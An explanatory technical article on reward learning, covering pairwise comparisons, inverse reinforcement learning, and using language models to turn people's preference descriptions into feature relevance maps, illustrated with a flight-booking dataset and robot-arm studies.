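# Using language models to turn descriptions of preferences into feature maps for reward learning

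## Learning a reward from comparisons and descriptions

Reward learning is the branch of machine learning that infers what people want from what they do, choose or say. It produces a reward model, a function that takes an option, such as a flight or a robot's path, and returns a number that is higher the better the option suits the person. Another program then looks for options with high numbers. Hardly anyone can write down their preferences as a formula, but most people can pick the better of two options, so engineers learn the function from people. To train a chatbot, developers have people compare pairs of answers, train a reward model on the comparisons, and then train the chatbot to give answers that the reward model scores highly. *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (2026) describes this as the standard approach.

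Comparisons are a slow way to find out why someone prefers one thing to another, so researchers have tried having people describe what matters to them in ordinary words. A language model takes the description and a fixed list of properties, and marks each property 1 if it matters to the person and 0 if it does not. These marks then help train the reward model.

### Features and a linear reward

A feature is a measurable property of an option. Lin, Fried and colleagues (2022), in *Inferring Rewards from Language in Context*, built a flight-booking task in which eight features stand for each flight: arrival time before a meeting, American, Delta, JetBlue, Southwest, longest stop, number of stops, and price. The four airline features are either 1 or 0, and the others vary continuously. The simplest reward over such a list is linear:

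r(x) = Σᵢ wᵢxᵢ

Here xᵢ is the value of feature i and wᵢ is its weight. The sign of a weight gives the direction of the preference, and its size gives the strength. In the flight task every weight is −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 or 1. Lin and colleagues drew the weights at random and gave them to paid participants, who had to convey them in their own words.

In *Pragmatic Feature Preferences*, Peng, Sun and colleagues (2024) had the language model GPT-4 turn participants' descriptions into relevance maps, which are vectors with a 1 for each feature that matters and a 0 for each that does not. One participant wrote, "i want the longest stop and the fewest number of stops". Read literally, this description mentions two of the eight features, so the matching map is (0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 1, 1, 0).

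Suppose the weights behind the description are 1 for the longest stop, −1 for the number of stops and 0 for every other feature. The table applies these weights to two invented flights, with the continuous features on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Feature | Map | Weight | Flight A | Flight B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arrival time before the meeting | 0 | 0 | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| American | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Delta | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
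| JetBlue | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Southwest | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Longest stop | 1 | 1 | 0.9 | 0.4 |
| Number of stops | 1 | −1 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Price | 0 | 0 | 0.7 | 0.2 |

Flight A scores 0.9 − 0.5 = 0.4 and flight B scores 0.4 − 1 = −0.6, so this traveller should take A.

A linear reward assumes that a preference can be broken down into features and that each feature contributes to the reward independently of the others. The first assumption can fail. Peng and colleagues give the example of someone who prefers a football to a basketball but has no preference about the bounciness, colour or size of balls.

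### Learning from comparisons

A learner does not see the weights. It sees that the traveller chose A over B, and it needs a rule that connects choices to scores. The usual rule dates from 1952, when Bradley and Terry proposed that each item has a positive strength p and that item i beats item j with probability pᵢ/(pᵢ + pⱼ). Lambert, in *Lecture 2*, of a course on training language models with human feedback, gets from there to the modern form by writing each strength as e raised to a score, which may be any number:

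P(A preferred to B) = e^r(A) / (e^r(A) + e^r(B)) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z))

The two flights differ by 1.0 in reward, so the model gives A a probability of 0.73. It expects the traveller to pick B the other 27% of the time, through inattention or some passing reason. Training looks for the weights that make the recorded choices most probable, which amounts to minimising the following loss, summed over all comparisons:

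loss = −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected))

If the traveller chose A, the true weights incur a loss of 0.31. A choice of B would cost them 1.31.

*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes this training as logistic regression on reward differences. With a linear reward, the difference is Σᵢ wᵢ(aᵢ − bᵢ), where aᵢ and bᵢ are the two flights' feature values. (According to *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024), Springall made strength in the Bradley-Terry model a linear combination of features in 1973.) If the learner begins with all weights at zero and takes one step of gradient descent, each weight moves in proportion to aᵢ − bᵢ. Because the traveller chose A, this step raises Delta's weight and lowers JetBlue's by more than it changes any other weight, although the traveller has no view on airlines. The weights on longest stop and price each rise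 half as much as Delta's, but only the longest stop matters to the traveller.

### Learning from demonstrations

Inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward from the actions of someone who already acts well. Ng and Russell set out the problem in 2000 as the inverse of reinforcement learning, which trains a system to act so as to collect reward. The version in *Masked IRL* (Hwang, Forsey-Smerek et al., 2025), used for a robot arm, models the probability that a person demonstrates a given path as proportional to e raised to the path's total reward. Training picks the reward that makes the recorded demonstrations most probable. Bradley-Terry is the same rule with only two options. A demonstration picks one path out of very many, so it can be more informative than a comparison. In the simulations of *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (2020), demonstrations were most informative at the start,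 and comparisons were more useful later, for fine-tuning.

Demonstrations do not determine a unique reward. *Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning* (2026) points out that a reward of zero everywhere makes any observed behaviour optimal. Less trivial ambiguities do more harm in practice. Hwang and colleagues describe a robot that sees a person carry a mug along a curved path. The person may want the mug close to a human, away from a laptop, or both, and the robot could even conclude that curved paths are good in themselves. Lin and colleagues give a similar example in which a traveller who books an expensive JetBlue flight may like JetBlue or may like expensive flights.

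### What the choices leave open

A comparison has two possible answers, so it carries at most one bit of information. Hwang and colleagues say that learning a single reward from comparisons often takes thousands of queries. In the flight task, eight weights with five possible values each make 5⁸ = 390,625 weight vectors. Singling out one of them takes at least 19 comparisons, even if every answer is correct and halves the number of remaining candidates. A correct relevance map with two 1s leaves only two weights to find, each with four possible non-zero values, which makes 16 candidates.

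The candidates can give the same predictions for the comparisons seen so far but different predictions for the next one. For example, a reward with weight 1 on Delta and 0 on everything else gives flight A a score of 1 and flight B a score of 0. The difference is the same as under the true weights, so the probability and loss are also the same. But suppose the traveller's next choice is between a Delta flight with two short stops and a Southwest flight with one long stop. The Delta reward gives the first a higher score, while the traveller prefers the second.

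More comparisons will usually show that the Delta reward is wrong, provided that airlines and stops vary independently in the data. But some ambiguity remains no matter how many comparisons are collected. For example, if every flight belongs to exactly one of the four airlines, adding 0.5 to all four airline weights raises every flight's score by 0.5, which doesn't change any choice.

Even with a large dataset, a reward model can learn to reward the wrong features when features are correlated. In *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, Tien, He and colleagues (2022) trained reward models on 52,326 comparisons in each of three simulated robot tasks, then trained robots to maximise the learned rewards. In a task where an arm feeds a patient, the reward model ordered 97.6% of unseen pairs correctly, but the robot succeeded in only 60% of attempts,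 against 99% for a robot trained on the true reward. Most of the recorded movements approached the mouth from the front, where the signed difference between the positions of spoon and mouth shrinks along with the distance. The model had learned to reward a low signed difference, so the robot moved the spoon past the mouth towards the back of the patient's head. In a task of reaching for a target, the model's accuracy was 96.6%, but the robot succeeded 10% of the time, against 83% with the true reward. Performance on this task improved drastically when Tien and colleagues removed the inputs that played no part in the true reward, such as joint angles.

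That last result is the best argument for finding out which features matter before training starts. The danger is probably smaller for flights, because a booking program only ranks the flights on offer, while a robot in training can drift into situations that the comparisons never covered, where the learned reward is badly wrong.

### Asking people which features matter

Language is an obvious place to look for the missing reason. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) notes that people can convey a great deal per judgement in words, and also that imprecise speech makes the words hard to turn into a reward model. One way around the imprecision is to ask a narrower question. Basu, Singhal and Dragan (2018), in *Learning from Richer Human Guidance*, did this for driving styles, with a linear reward over seven features, among them speed,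 distance to other cars and position in the lane. People compared two simulated drives and then named the feature most responsible for their choice. The learner treats the answer as noisy evidence about the weights:

P(person names feature i) ∝ exp(β · |wᵢ| · |aᵢ − bᵢ|)

β represents how reliably the person answers. Basu and colleagues keep the sign on the weight in their main formula but take absolute values when they fit β to real answers. Only the absolute form works for features people want low, such as price. In the flight example, the longest stop and the number of stops each account for 0.5 of the difference between A and B, and the other six features account for none. A traveller who answers reliably will name one of those two, and that single answer makes the Delta reward look unlikely.

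Ten students each answered 20 plain comparisons and 20 comparisons with a feature question. They then compared the drives that the two resulting rewards produced in ten test scenes, and chose the drive from the feature-question reward 74% of the time. Some of that gain may have come from easier comparisons. In a pilot, people compared drives more reliably when they were also asked a feature question, with a fitted reliability of 5.65 against 1.6 without one. Basu and colleagues suggest this is because their algorithm favours pairs that differ in only a few features.

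The researchers also let people answer "I don't know". In simulation, for one true reward, this option raised the probability the learner assigned to nearly correct weights from 0.6 to 0.8. When the learner also accounted for such answers when choosing its questions, the probability dropped to 0.23, which surprised the researchers. The method has two drawbacks. People must understand the features, and they face an extra question at each comparison, which they answer by naming a single feature.

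A less demanding design shows people the full list once and has them tick what matters. Peng and colleagues considered it for the flight task but used a language model instead, because ticking means collecting more data from people and people can tick the wrong things. For the second reason they cite *Diagnosis, Feedback, Adaptation* (Peng, Netanyahu and colleagues, 2023). In that study's pilot, five people watched a simulated robot arm fail and tried to pick out the relevant properties of the scene, and none did better than chance. But they were diagnosing a fault in an opaque system, which is harder than stating one's own tastes, so the pilot is only indirect evidence that people tick their own preferences wrongly. The study's main experiment, with 20 people, is more relevant and more encouraging. When the goal made a property matter, as in an instruction to go to the blue object, participants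 recognised 79% of the time that a version with another colour would not do.

There is firmer evidence that language models save people effort. In *Learning with Language-Guided State Abstractions* (Peng, Sucholutsky and colleagues, 2024), 18 people specified the relevant features for robot tasks from a list of 29 object types and 81 colours and textures, once by typing their selections into a file and once by correcting selections GPT-4 had made. Correcting took significantly less time (p < 0.001). Robots trained on the selections people typed themselves also outperformed robots trained without any, so people can evidently choose useful features when they have the time. Choosing from eight entries is not tedious the way choosing from 110 is, so for flights the stronger reason to use a language model is that it can work from remarks the traveller has already made.

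## What a relevance map records and what it loses

A remark about a flight can convey four things about a feature: that the traveller mentioned it, that it matters, in which direction, and how much. A relevance map stores only whether each feature matters. In the flight data of Lin and colleagues, one user typed "american" and another typed "anything but american". Both remarks produce the map (0, 1, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0), with the features in the same order as before, even though the first user seems to want American and the second refuses it.

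### Mention, relevance, direction and weight

Whether a remark mentions a feature depends on the remark's words, while the feature's relevance, direction and strength depend on its weight. A feature is relevant if its weight is not zero. The table shows these four properties separately for three remarks from the data.

| Remark | Features mentioned | Relevance map | Direction | Strength |
|---|---|---|---|---|
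| "american or delta prefered. more stops good, but long length of stops bad" | American, Delta, number of stops, longest stop | (0, 1, 1, 0, 0, 1, 1, 0) | Positive for American, Delta and number of stops; negative for longest stop | Not stated |
| "anything but american" | American | (0, 1, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0) | Negative | Not stated, though the wording is strong |
| "i like the flight that is $64" | Price | Unclear | Not stated | Not stated |

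The first remark is the easy case, because every feature it mentions matters and the wording shows which way the traveller's preference runs on each. But it doesn't show how the traveller would trade one feature against another, such as whether they would take a JetBlue flight with three short stops over a Delta flight with one.

The $64 remark mentions price, but price may not matter to this user at all. Suppose the three flights cost $64, $210 and $380. The user may want the cheapest, or may want the only Delta flight, which happens to cost $64, and mention the price only to identify it. A parser would at least need to see the three flights to tell which, but the prompt that Peng and colleagues describe does not include them.

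People sometimes mention a feature only to say that it doesn't matter to them. *LISTEN to Your Preferences* (Jovine, Ye and colleagues, 2025) includes a sample preference with the sentence "I have no preference for airline." The language model in that paper returns a full set of weights instead of a map. A program that built a map by marking every feature mentioned in the text would put a 1 on all four airlines, but the correct entries are 0.

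It must also be common in this dataset for users to leave out features that matter. Each of the eight features has one of five equally likely weights, including zero, so on average 6.4 features matter. Only about 6% of rewards have four or fewer non-zero weights, so a user who names four features has usually left out others that matter. Peng and colleagues treat unnamed features as irrelevant, so their maps will often omit relevant features even when GPT-4 interprets the description perfectly.

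Relevance also depends on how the feature list encodes the options. In the earlier "anything but american" example, when every flight has exactly one airline, adding the same amount to all four airline weights changes no choices. A weight of −1 on American and 0 on the other three is therefore equivalent to 0 on American and 1 on each of the others. The first reward has the map (0, 1, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0) and the second has (0, 0, 1, 1, 1, 0, 0, 0). Both describe this traveller's choices correctly, but at most one can match the hidden weights, so a parser can get a lower score for a map that fits the person well.

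A linear reward can't express some preferences. One user wrote "i prefer delta if affordable". The map can mark both Delta and price as relevant, but no pair of fixed weights can make the preference for Delta depend on the price.

### Counting the loss

The first remark in the table gives a map with four 1s and four 0s, which allows 256 of the 390,625 possible weight vectors. Nearly all of the reduction comes from the 0s, which mark the features the traveller never mentioned. Each 0 fixes a weight exactly and divides the number of candidates by five, so the four 0s bring the total down to 625. Each 1 rules out only one of a weight's five possible values, so the four 1s bring the total from 625 to 4⁴ = 256.

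The words themselves would have narrowed the candidates further, to 16, because they give a direction for all four features and so leave two possible values for each. Picking one out of 16 takes at least four error-free comparisons, compared with at least eight for one out of 256.

The direction matters more than candidate counts suggest. If positive and negative weights are equally likely, the average weight of a feature marked 1 is zero. A program that had only a perfect relevance map would therefore give every flight the same expected score, and could do no better than choose at random. If it also had the directions, it could give all four features weights of equal size with the correct signs. Its scores would then have a correlation of at least 0.94 with the true ones, whichever of the 16 combinations of sizes is the right one, provided the features vary independently and by similar amounts.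 The correlation is this high because the largest non-zero weight in this task is only twice the smallest. Equal weights would work less well for a real traveller who cares ten times as much about price as about the airline.

The same arithmetic shows why guessing directions is risky. If all four true weights are equally large and the program gets one sign wrong, the correlation drops to 0.5. With two signs wrong, it is zero. A parser that returns only relevance cannot make this mistake, and leaves the signs to evidence that may be more reliable. In Peng and colleagues' method, that evidence is the comparisons. In the full version, people also judge feature by feature, saying for example whether they prefer the size of mushroom A or mushroom B, and each answer gives a direction.

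A few choices, with no verbal description, can supply much of what a relevance map leaves out, at least when there are few features. Qiu, Sha and colleagues (2025), in *Bayesian Teaching Enables Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models*, tested this on a smaller version of the flight task with four features and 624 possible travellers. A program that applies Bayes' rule exactly started with all 624 equally likely, was given a traveller's choices from five sets of three flights, and predicted choices from new sets of three. It was right 58% of the time after one choice and 81% after five. Five choices among three flights have at most 3⁵ = 243 possible outcomes, too few to tell all 624 travellers apart, so the program predicted most choices correctly without having determined the exact weights.

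The program in that study stores a probability for every possible set of weights. A relevance map is a crude special case of this. A 0 puts all the probability on a weight of zero, and a 1 spreads it evenly over the four other values. A full distribution could also express that price probably matters and that cheaper is probably better. Language models can learn to represent something like this distribution internally. Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs Allow*, examined a version of the model Gemma 2 that Qiu and colleagues had trained to imitate the Bayesian program. They could recover approximate probabilities for the five possible weights of each feature from the model's internal activations. The model's recommendations matched the program's 84% of the time, against 69% for a version trained on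 the travellers' actual choices. But these models learned from choices, not from travellers' descriptions of their preferences.

### Splitting a remark into features and sentiment

*Learning Rewards from Linguistic Feedback* (Sumers, Ho and colleagues, 2020) describes an earlier method that kept the direction and a rough measure of strength. The method was built for a game in which one player steers a robot to collect coloured shapes and a partner, who can see the shapes' values, sends chat messages. Each object is worth between −10 and 10. Colour shows the sign of the value, and shape shows its magnitude. There are three colours and three shapes, and the learner has to find a weight for each of the nine combinations.

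The method turns a message into two things. One is a vector f of target features, the features that the message is about. The other is a single number ζ, the sentiment, which is positive for praise and negative for criticism. The model assumes that the sentiment is the combined weight of the target features plus some noise:

ζ = Σᵢ fᵢwᵢ + ε, where ε is normally distributed with mean 0 and variance σ²

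This is ordinary linear regression, with the sentiment as the outcome and the reward weights as the unknown coefficients. The Bayesian version starts with a normal distribution over each weight, with mean 0 and variance 25, and updates it after each message. Sumers and colleagues set the noise variance σ² to 0.5. For example, the message "The light-blue squares are high valued" has a sentiment of 13 and one target feature, blue squares. The estimated weight of blue squares rises from 0 to 13 × 25/(25 + 0.5) = 12.7, its variance falls from 25 to 0.49, and the other eight weights do not change.

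The estimate of 12.7 is higher than the value of any object in the game. The sentiment score comes from VADER, a program that rates how positive or negative a text sounds, and the researchers multiplied its output by 30. The sign of ζ is therefore more trustworthy than its size, which reflects how emphatic the words are and is only loosely related to how much the object is worth.

How the method fills in f depends on the kind of message:

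- Descriptive messages, such as "I think Yellow is bad", name features. Here f starts as a vector of 1s and 0s that marks the features in the message, much like a relevance map.
- Evaluative messages, such as "Keep it up excellent", judge what the robot has just done, so f counts the objects that the robot collected.
- Imperative messages, such as "Top left would have been better", point to something the robot should have done, so f counts the objects in that corner.

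In 1,040 messages from 104 pairs of people, 63% of episodes contained evaluative feedback, 34% contained descriptive feedback and 6% contained imperative feedback. Teachers tended to begin with descriptions and switch to praise and criticism as the learner improved. A parser that extracts only feature names would get nothing from "Keep it up excellent", though the message is informative to anyone who saw what the robot did.

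Sumers and colleagues compared two versions of the method. The literal version works as described above. The pragmatic version adds two assumptions about what speakers imply. If a message names something without praise or criticism, as in "pink circles", this version assigns it a positive sentiment of 15. It also lowers the weights of features that the message leaves out. As a third learner, the researchers trained a small neural network on the human games to predict the weights directly from the message and the robot's behaviour.

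The researchers then recruited 148 more people to teach these three learners live. The score is the percentage of the highest possible reward that a learner earned, averaged over ten levels. The last column gives results from a separate test in which the learners received only descriptive messages from many teachers.

| Learner | Replayed human messages | Live teachers | Descriptive messages only |
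|---|---|---|---|
| Literal | 30.6 | 34.7 | 40.6 |
| Pragmatic | 38.2 | 42.8 | 58.2 |
| Neural network | 25.3 | 35.0 | 53.2 |
| Human | – | 44.3 | – |

The pragmatic learner performed almost as well as the human learners, who had the advantage of seeing their score after each level. With live teachers, it outperformed the literal version by a statistically significant margin (p = 0.019). The pragmatic learner makes two assumptions that the literal version lacks, and the comparison doesn't show how much each contributed.

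This way of reading direction would fail on some of the flight remarks. The method cuts messages at punctuation marks, so it correctly splits "more stops good, but long length of stops bad" into two pieces with opposite sentiments. But "i want the longest stop and the fewest number of stops" has no punctuation, so it would stay in one piece with a single sentiment, and both features would get the same direction when they need opposite ones. "Anything but american" contains no obvious word of praise or blame, so VADER would probably rate it as neutral, and the pragmatic rule would then count it in American's favour. The neural network also mishandled descriptions with negative sentiment, which were rare in its training data. A present-day language model should find all three remarks easy, so these failures reflect the limits of 2020's tools more than a problem with having a parser return directions.

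### What a remark says and which flight it picks out

Lin and colleagues used a second source of evidence, the flight the user is asking for. Their dataset, FLIGHTPREF, comes from a game between two paid workers, a user and an assistant. Both see three flights, but only the user sees the reward. In the first round, the user describes the flight they want. Each later round has three new flights, and the assistant either books one or asks for another description. A correct booking earns 25 points, a wrong one loses 100, and asking for another description loses 20. Users therefore have a reason to say things that will still be useful in later rounds. The dataset contains 2,568 utterances from 813 games.

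The preferences in the dataset are artificial. A user given a positive weight on price has to ask for expensive flights, and one wrote "paying more is important". Lin and colleagues suggest that later work could use people's real preferences, starting from the assumption that most people like cheap flights. The current dataset is a hard test for any parser that uses common sense to guess whether a user wants more or less of a feature. Parsers that return only relevance don't have this disadvantage.

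The model starts from an account of how users choose their words. A user with weights w who sees a set of flights produces a remark with this probability:

P(remark | w, flights) = α · P_action(remark | w, flights) + (1 − α) · P_reward(remark | w)

P_reward is the probability of the remark as a description of the user's preferences in general. P_action is its probability as a way of getting the right flight booked now. It has two parts, which flight a user with those weights would want and which words would pick that flight out:

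P_action(remark | w, flights) = Σ over flights P(remark | flight, flights) · P(user wants flight | w, flights)

The parameter α, which Lin and colleagues call nearsightedness, says how much users care about the current booking compared with later ones. They set it to 0.5. Bayes' rule then turns the account around, so that weights become more probable if they would have made the user likely to say what they said:

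P(w | remark, flights) ∝ P(remark | w, flights) · P(w)

One remark in the data is "jetblue one". Suppose the user is choosing between a JetBlue flight for $64, a Delta flight for $210 and an American flight for $380. Suppose also that the user likes either JetBlue, low prices or high prices, and that these three rewards are equally likely before the remark. If the remark points to a flight, assume for simplicity that a user who wants the JetBlue flight has a 0.2 chance of saying it and that a user who wants another flight never does. If the remark describes preferences, assume that a user who likes JetBlue has a 0.2 chance of saying it and any other user has a 0.01 chance. The table gives the probability of each reward after the remark.

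| Reward | From the flight only (α = 1) | From the description only (α = 0) | From both (α = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likes JetBlue | 50% | 91% | 64.5% |
| Likes low prices | 50% | 4.5% | 33.9% |
| Likes high prices | 0% | 4.5% | 1.6% |

With both sources, the most likely explanation is that the person likes JetBlue, but a preference for low prices remains a serious possibility because the JetBlue flight is also the cheapest. A relevance map for "jetblue one" would have a 1 for JetBlue and a 0 for price, which rules out the preference for low prices. The description "i like the flight that is $64" contains almost no information about the reward, so the model would learn mainly from which flight costs $64 and what else is good about it.

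The actual system processes the remarks with two versions of BERT, an early language model. One identifies the flight and the other scores descriptions of rewards. Lin and colleagues measured how often the learned weights picked the right flight from 1,000 new random sets of three, where chance is 33%. The model that used only the flight was right 52.8% of the time, the one that used only the description 57.8%, and the one that used both 59.1%. Adding the flight to the description improved accuracy by a statistically significant but small amount. The test set was the 91 highest-scoring games, in which the players had communicated best, so the descriptions were probably more informative than usual.

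For comparison, the researchers gave an oracle the exact weights of a few randomly chosen features and no information about the rest. It was right 43.0% of the time with one feature, 51.5% with two, 60.2% with three and 64.7% with four. A few remarks therefore gave about the same accuracy as three exact weights. This oracle differs from an oracle map, which contains the correct relevance of all eight features but none of their signs. Used alone in the same test, an oracle map would score 33%.

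Whether the description or the flight helps more depends on the remark. The description had its largest advantage on a long message that covered several airlines, stopovers and the time before meetings. The flight-only model had its largest lead, 37 percentage points, on "the cheaper the better". That remark makes clear that price matters and that lower is better, but it doesn't mention the other seven features, and the flight the user wanted gave some evidence about those. A model that always picked the better of the two sources would have reached 62.9%, so there was room to combine them more effectively.

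Descriptions are most useful at the start of a game, because users tend to mention the features with the most extreme weights. (A mention is therefore weak evidence of a large weight, which a 0/1 map can't record.) In later rounds, users often repeat the same features, while each new flight they ask for gives new evidence about all eight.

The flight-only evidence was at a disadvantage because the system correctly identified which flight a remark referred to only 74% of the time. When Lin and colleagues left out the rounds in which it was wrong, the combined model was about six points better than the description-only model after six remarks. An app that lets people click on the flight they want would avoid this error. Peng and colleagues' setup avoids it too, because their reward model receives the traveller's actual choice as comparisons. Their learner therefore still gets the evidence from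 the chosen flight, and the real losses are the direction and strength of the preferences that the traveller put into words.

### Instructions and descriptions

The $64 remark works like an order to book a certain flight, while "more stops good" gives general information about the user. In *How to talk so AI will learn*, Sumers, Hawkins and colleagues (2022) studied when people use each kind of language. Their setting is a guided mushroom-picking trip. Each mushroom has one of three colours and one of three textures. Each colour and texture has a weight of −2, −1, 0, 1 or 2, and a mushroom's value is the sum of its two weights.

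An instruction names one of the nine mushrooms. A listener who takes it literally picks that mushroom if it is there, and otherwise picks at random. Each patch in the study contains three different mushrooms, so the named one is present in a third of all possible patches. A description gives one feature and its weight, such as "blue is −2", which conveys that feature's relevance, direction and strength but nothing about the other features. A description narrows the 5⁶ = 15,625 possible sets of weights to 3,125. Knowing only that blue matters would narrow them to 12,500.

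Sumers and colleagues assume that speakers choose whatever will earn the listener the most reward over H patches, where the speaker can see only the first:

U = (1/H) · U_present + (1 − 1/H) · U_future

H is the number of patches that count toward the total, so the current patch is all of the total when H = 1 and a quarter of it when H = 4. In simulations, instructions are best when H = 1, since they always identify the best mushroom in view, and descriptions are better when the listener must choose alone many times. Instructions do better relative to descriptions when a patch contains more mushrooms, because a single feature is then less likely to identify the best one.

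In one simulated patch, the best choice is a red spotted mushroom. A speaker with a short horizon steers the listener towards it. A speaker with a longer horizon warns against blue, and one with a very long horizon talks about green, which is irrelevant to this patch but is the most useful thing to know in general. Similarly, when a relevance map accompanies a comparison, a person who describes their general tastes may name features on which the two options don't differ and leave out a minor feature that settled the choice.

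The researchers tested the theory with 99 people, who each advised 28 tourists by choosing an instruction or a description from menus. The tourists visited one, two or four patches. Of the 99 people, 96 used both kinds of advice, and people favoured instructions for tourists visiting one patch and descriptions for the others. The menus give a cleaner result than free text would, but they rule out mixed remarks such as "one stop that is short", which are common in the flight data.

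The study then compared ways of interpreting the 2,772 pieces of advice. A literal listener earned an average of 0.79 per mushroom in future patches. A pragmatic listener, which infers the weights and horizon that would have led a speaker to give the advice, earned 0.94. Most of the gain came from instructions. A listener told to take the red spotted mushroom can infer something about the weights if it can see which mushrooms the speaker passed over, even though the instruction doesn't state any preferences. A parser would need to see the other two flights to do the same with the $64 remark.

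Silence about a feature also rules out less for the pragmatic listener than it does in a relevance map. In the simulations of *How to talk so AI will learn*, when a speaker says that green is +2, the listener infers that no texture is likely to have a weight of −2 or +2, since the speaker would probably have mentioned one that mattered so much. The listener still allows for textures with smaller nonzero weights, which a 0 in a relevance map rules out.

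## Prompting a language model to fill in the map

A language model can fill in a relevance map well only if the prompt makes clear what the features are and what it means for a feature to matter. Researchers have described four quite different prompt designs, one for flights, two for robot arms and one for a simulated car.

### Four designs

For the flight task, Peng and colleagues gave GPT-4 a person's description and the full feature list, and GPT-4 returned all eight entries at once. Their paper does not include the prompt. They say they did not try to engineer it for robustness and expect that doing so would improve their results.

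In language-guided abstraction (LGA), a method for teaching robots, Peng and colleagues prompted GPT-4 about one entry of the map at a time. The entries are 29 object types and 81 colours and textures, and GPT-4 has to identify which of them could apply to the target of a command such as "Bring me the heart". A fixed message describes the robot arm and lists all 110 entries. A second message contains the command, one entry and a question about whether the target object could have that type or colour. GPT-4 reasons step by step and gives its final answer, yes or no, on the last line. The program repeats this for every entry, so each command takes 110 questions.

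In LGA, a "yes" means that a feature value is acceptable, while a 1 in a relevance map means that the feature matters. For "Bring me the heart", GPT-4 answered yes for all 81 colours and textures, because a heart of any colour will do. A relevance map with one entry for colour would have a 0 there for the same reason. Anyone who adapts the LGA prompt to flights therefore has to ask whether the price matters, instead of whether a suitable flight could cost $300.

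Hwang and colleagues used GPT-4o to fill in the maps in Masked IRL, their method for a robot arm that carries a mug. The map covers 19 numbers. Twelve give the position and rotation of the robot's gripper, and seven give the positions of a person, a laptop and a table. GPT-4o first explains, for each number, whether the robot needs to pay attention to it, then writes the 0s and 1s as JSON, a text format that programs can read. Because the entries are raw coordinates and not features like "distance from the laptop", the prompt includes advice on geometry. For example, it includes a tip to use horizontal distance for bulky objects such as a person, and a description of how to find the rotation entry that shows whether the mug is upright. With clear instructions, GPT-4o marked every number that mattered, but about a fifth of the numbers it marked were irrelevant.

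*QuickLAP* (Abi Nader, Lee and colleagues, 2025) learns from drivers who take the wheel of a simulated self-driving car and explain why. GPT-4o is given the explanation, a short definition of each of six features, and how much the driver's correction changed each feature. It returns a JSON list of 0s and 1s, with no written reasoning. A second call estimates how much the weight of each feature should change, and QuickLAP combines this estimate with the correction. The temperature, which sets how much randomness goes into the model's choice of words, is 0.1 for the first call and 0.3 for the second. Each call took between 0.4 and 1.5 seconds. Written reasoning would take longer, which is one reason to leave it out when a driver is waiting.

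The prompt for the second call is contradictory because it requires a change "with direction" but limits the number to between 0 and 6, so the model cannot express a decrease. The mistake probably did little harm in the experiments, where all the true weights were positive, but it would matter for a traveller who dislikes high prices.

| Design | Model | Entries | Further information in the prompt | Reasoning first | Output |
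|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flight task | GPT-4 | 8 | Feature list | Not stated | Eight 0s and 1s |
| LGA | GPT-4 | 110 | Description of the robot's task, list of all entries | Yes | Yes or no, once per entry |
| Masked IRL | GPT-4o | 19 | Description of the scene, advice on geometry | Yes | JSON with five lists |
| QuickLAP | GPT-4o | 6 | Feature definitions, change in each feature | No | JSON with one list |

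The researchers tested only one of these choices, the extra information in QuickLAP, by removing it. The best evidence on the others comes from text annotation, where language models assign short texts labels from a fixed list, much as a parser does with a flight description.

### Names and definitions

The prompt should define each feature, because a name alone can be ambiguous. "Arrival time before meeting", for example, could be a time of day or a number of hours. QuickLAP gives every feature a short description, such as "How well the car stays centered in its lane". The prompt should also define what it means for a feature to matter, because a model might otherwise mark only the features a person likes and skip those they want to avoid.

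There is good evidence that vague prompts make a model's labels less reliable. *Revisiting Prompt Sensitivity in Large Language Models for Text Classification* (2026) compared minimal prompts with prompts that explain the task and the possible labels. The fuller prompts gave better results that depended less on wording, and worked examples helped in the same way.

Full instructions may not be enough, because prompts with the same meaning can still produce different labels. In *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026), results from a prompt with rearranged clauses differed from those of other wordings by 8 to 28 percentage points, though swapping in synonyms made no significant difference. *What Is Actually Being Annotated?* (2026) found this sensitivity mainly in tasks that call for interpretation. Marking Delta as relevant in "i prefer delta if affordable" takes little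 interpretation. It is much less clear whether price matters to someone who likes "the flight that is $64", so the prompt's wording would be most likely to change the map in cases like this.

A developer can test whether a definition has any effect by changing it and keeping the rest of the prompt the same. *Measuring Definition Sensitivity in LLM Annotation of Social Science Concepts* (2026) does this for labels such as protest and terrorism, and compares the resulting changes in the labels with those produced by a mere paraphrase. *Definitions, Label Names, or Demonstrations?* (2026) compares six versions of one prompt with different combinations of label names, definitions and worked examples. Either design would work for flights and would show, for instance, whether the model applies the definition of the longest stop or just reacts to the word "stop".

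### One question or several

A model that fills in the whole map at once may give each feature less attention, and its earlier entries may influence later ones. *Large Language Models Do Multi-Label Classification Differently* (2025) found that language models appear to predict labels one at a time, even within a single answer. Asking about each feature separately removes this influence but makes inconsistent answers more likely. Given the LGA command to bring a vowel with multiple colours, GPT-4 accepted seven of the ten swirl patterns but rejected red, purple and dark red swirl. It also accepted plain yellow. It might have treated the ten swirls alike if it had judged them together.

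The largest test of joint questions supports using them for short lists of variables. In *Researchers waste 80% of LLM annotation costs*, Pipal, Vogel and colleagues (2026) had eight language models label tweets about content moderation, using either a separate prompt for each variable or prompts that covered 4, 10 or 25 variables together. With up to 10 variables per prompt, seven of the eight models stayed within 2.2 percentage points of their accuracy with separate prompts. With 25, those seven lost between 1.6 and 6.1 points, and the smallest OpenAI model, GPT-5-nano, lost 15.5. A four-variable prompt padded to the length of the 25-variable one did as well as the ordinary four-variable prompt, so the number of decisions caused the loss, not the amount of text.

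Eight flight features fall within the safe range, but the 19 numbers in Masked IRL and the 110 entries in LGA do not. Even for eight features, a 2.2-point difference in accuracy per entry could matter if the reward model depends on the whole map. If errors are independent, a parser that gets each entry right 97.2% of the time gets all eight right 80% of the time. At 95% per entry, this drops to 66%.

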